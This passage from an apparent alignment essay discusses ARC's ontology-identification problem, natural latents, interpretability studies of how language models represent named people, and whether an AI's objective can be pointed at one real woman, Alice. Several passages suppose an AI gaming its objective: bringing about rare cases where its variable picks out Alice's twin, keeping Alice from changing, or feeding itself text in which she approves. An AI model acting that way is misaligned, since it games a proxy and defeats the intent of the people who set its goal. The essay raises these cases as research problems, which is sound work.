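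Researchers who responded to ARC's request for feedback suspected that a fully automatic solution was impossible. They defined an automated ontology identifier as a procedure that takes a predictor and a finite set of easy, correctly labelled cases and produces a reporter. The reporter must be safe, meaning it never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly output "no". It must also generalize, meaning it correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The procedure may rely on the predictor's calculations containing the information the reporter needs in a reasonably simple form.

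These are modest requirements, but the researchers argued that they lead a long way:

1. Suppose the identifier produces a reporter that correctly says "yes" in one new case.
2. Because the reporter is never wrong when it says "yes", the designers can add that case to the easy set without checking it.
3. They train another predictor, run the identifier on the larger set and get at least one more case.
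4. As long as suitable predictors can be found, this process has nowhere to stop until it has covered every case.
5. So a finite set of easy labels would be enough to answer the question everywhere, including in situations so strange that people would have to decide how to extend the concept.

People make such decisions according to what they value. In one of the group's examples, surgery turns a dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Rotating the dog would have been harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. A system that knows not to extend "healthy" to the mirrored dog seems to know what we want from dogs, and it couldn't have learned that from a set of labels about healthy dogs. The group found this implausible but did not prove a contradiction, or show that the process would reach the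 last case.

One critic said the argument goes wrong by starting with cases in which the question has a clear answer and ending with cases in which it doesn't. If the unclear cases are excluded from the start, the argument shows only that the process answers every clear case, which is the desired result. If they are included, the assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found becomes much stronger, so a strange conclusion is unsurprising.

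Another critic thought a reporter didn't need to give a definite answer in every case. It could output "ambiguous" when someone has taken the diamond apart and reassembled it, and the AI could choose plans that keep the diamond clearly safe. The group replied that knowing where ambiguity begins already requires knowledge of human values, since nothing about mirroring itself shows that it is more dangerous than rotation. A third participant thought some extensions, such as the logical consequences of the labelled cases, were safe regardless of what anyone valued.

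The critics seem to be right that the argument doesn't rule out a reporter for clear cases. But some cases only look clear, like the mirrored dog, and "is this Alice?" has many of them. She is still Alice after dental work. If a stroke left her memory intact but made her indifferent to other people's suffering, her doctors would say she was still Alice, but a designer who wanted her moral judgment should say she wasn't. Labels collected from Alice's ordinary life wouldn't distinguish the doctors' purpose from the designer's. If the AI could choose plans that keep the answer clear, it might avoid such cases, but it would then have a reason to keep Alice from changing.

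### Natural latents for one teacup

Natural latents give more reason to hope that translation is possible. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the AI's variables determine any concept that can be worked out from either of two parts of a system and that accounts for everything the two parts share. The temperature of a gas, for example, can be worked out from either half of the gas. In practice, concepts usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the size of the error matters.

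Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol starts with no idea of the bias. She flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always agree. Once she has seen the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first result is only 0.058 bits. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so anyone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result. The bias therefore almost determines the result, even though the two come from different ways of describing the coin.

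A limit on average uncertainty can still allow rare failures. If the AI's variable picks out Alice 99.9% of the time and her twin the rest of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.011 bits, a tenth of Carol's limit. An AI that looks for worlds with a high score might bring about one of the rare cases where the variable picks out the twin.

The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two parts. The same two researchers had earlier tried to apply natural latents to word meanings in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), where they said they didn't yet know how to relax this assumption gracefully. This is a difficulty for alignment, because a powerful AI is useful largely to the extent that it predicts better than we do.

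In a small test, two training runs of the same sorting program, begun from different starting points, each divided about 150 iris flowers into groups based on their measurements. A flower's group in one run carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing its group in the other run left 0.22 bits of uncertainty, so the runs agreed on about 86% of the information. A shared word could therefore refer to a group in both runs. But these groups are kinds of flower, so the test doesn't show that a shared word could pick out an individual person such as Alice.

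For individuals, the researchers consider a teacup made of particles that keep the same positions relative to one another. Two variables describe it almost completely:

- Its geometry is the arrangement of the particles. Anyone can work it out from the cup's state at a single moment, and if the cup moves around randomly for long enough, the geometry is all that an early state reveals about a much later one. It is therefore a natural latent across time.
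- Its trajectory is the path it takes. The path of any one particle reveals the path of the whole cup, given the geometry, so the trajectory is a natural latent across the particles.

The word "teacup" then refers to a cluster of similar geometries. This particular cup has its own geometry and trajectory, so the theory also covers individuals, at least in outline.

The cup is an individual mostly because of its trajectory. Two cups from the same factory have nearly the same geometry, but they are never in the same place at the same time. Alice's genome is a good candidate for a natural latent, since nearly every cell in her body contains it, but her identical twin has the same genome and nearly the same face. The twins' locations always differ, as the cups' do, so the path Alice's body has taken since birth is unique to her. Using that path as a pointer requires specifying where it is, so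 the definition again depends on position, which Strawson thought a description could not do without.

The sketch also can't yet single out one person from another, because its definition of geometry assumes the environment contains a single object. If there are two cups on the table, the definition produces one variable that covers both, and the researchers say they would need to change the model to get a variable for each. Likewise, if Alice and her twin were in the same room, the definition would return the pair.

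Two years later, *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) still lists the distinction between a category and an instance as something that work on natural latents should handle better. It proposes testing the mathematics on pairs such as dogs in general and a dog called Fido, but doesn't yet work through any of them.

A separate difficulty is that the state of a person's mind may not be visible in any small part of it. In an online discussion of natural latents, one participant imagined a tiny machine built atom by atom. One of its arms might be in the same position whether the machine was travelling or collecting material, so no single piece would reveal what the whole was doing. Such a state would not satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, which require each part to reveal the concept. The reply was that this was an active topic of research. Alice's considered judgment may be a property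 of this kind if it depends on how thousands of memories combine.

### What language models represent about particular people

Natural latents concern ideal reasoners, but *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines real networks, Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active mainly for known names and others mainly for unknown ones, across all four categories.

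These components also affected what the models did. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" component, a model refused to answer questions about a player it recognized. Strengthening a "known" component made it invent facts about people it did not recognize. So the models had a general signal for whether they recognized a name, which is much less than a representation of the person with that name.

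*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tended to decline questions about people by default, but less so when it recognized the name. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining, even though it couldn't recall a paper he had written.

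Whether a model answers correctly about someone can also depend on which name the question starts from. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result is hard to explain if GPT-4 had one record for each person and used it for questions in both directions. So the part of a network that responds to "Alice" may not be the part that responds to "the woman who runs the laboratory".

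More recent work suggests that concepts are generally hard to isolate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested whether methods for finding components can separate concepts chosen in advance. A component usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many components. Changing a single component often affected several concepts, even under idealized conditions. None of these concepts was of a particular person, but a pointer using one component that seemed to stand for Alice would probably capture only part of what the network represents about her. An AI that tried to increase that component's activity could also change other things.

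### The name, the public figure and the woman

Even a perfectly isolated representation might be of the wrong thing. Suppose Alice is a well-known scientist. A language model trained on text would learn what people write about her. If a newspaper invented an interview in which she praised a political party, and other papers repeated it, the model's representation of her would change even though her opinions hadn't. If she privately changed her mind about the party, the representation would stay the same. It represents a public figure with the opinions that the text attributes to her, but U(w) has to depend on Alice's actual opinions, including those she would form only after long reflection.

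Most people are not public figures. If Alice is an ordinary engineer, the training data may contain almost nothing about her, and the model's response to her name will combine information about many women called Alice. Designers could give the model her emails, as researchers in the digital-twin experiments gave language models people's interviews, but the designers would then be defining her by recordings again.

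A model may still refer to her when it uses her name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that this is possible because the model's training text links it to the bearers of names, much as Kripke's chains of speakers do. A critic replies that a model's words have only the interpretations that human readers give them. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that writes "Alice was born in Leeds" when Alice was actually born in York has said something false about one particular woman.

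A sentence can be about Alice because of its history, but an objective needs more than that. If a designer builds P out of a component in the network, P is a number that the network calculates, and the AI can raise it without consulting Alice, for instance by filling its own inputs with text in which she approves. To make the objective depend on Alice, the designer would have to specify the route from the number back through the training text to the woman it describes. The AI's learned concept can help it recognize her, but specifying the route is as hard as it was for Kripke's chains.
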